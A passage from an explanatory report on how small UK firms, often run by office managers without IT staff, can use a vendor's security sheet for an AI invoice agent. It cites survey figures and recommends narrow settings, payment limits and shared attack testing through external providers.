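In most small firms, the person who receives the sheet has another job. The UK government survey found that only 3% of micro businesses had someone in an IT role in charge of cyber security. In small businesses, which have 10 to 49 staff, the person in charge was most often an office manager. Only 12% of micro businesses and 22% of small ones reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large ones.

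An office manager could still do the most valuable parts of the procedure in an afternoon: read the first page, leave the safe settings alone, set the payment limit, and tell the clerks when to phone a supplier. Such a firm could not realistically run an attack test. If the sheet reports no test for an important danger, the firm should keep the agent away from tasks that carry it. For example, the agent could read invoices and draft proposals without being connected to the payment system.

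Outside help is fairly common. In the same survey, 44% of micro businesses and 64% of small ones had an external cyber security provider, and businesses were far more likely to get information from IT consultants than from the government's National Cyber Security Centre. Vendors should therefore let customers have change notices sent to their provider too. A provider with 50 clients using the same invoice agent could run one attack test for all of them and give them all the same narrow settings. Some providers earn commission on the software they recommend, so the office manager should ask about commission before relying on a provider's view of the agent.
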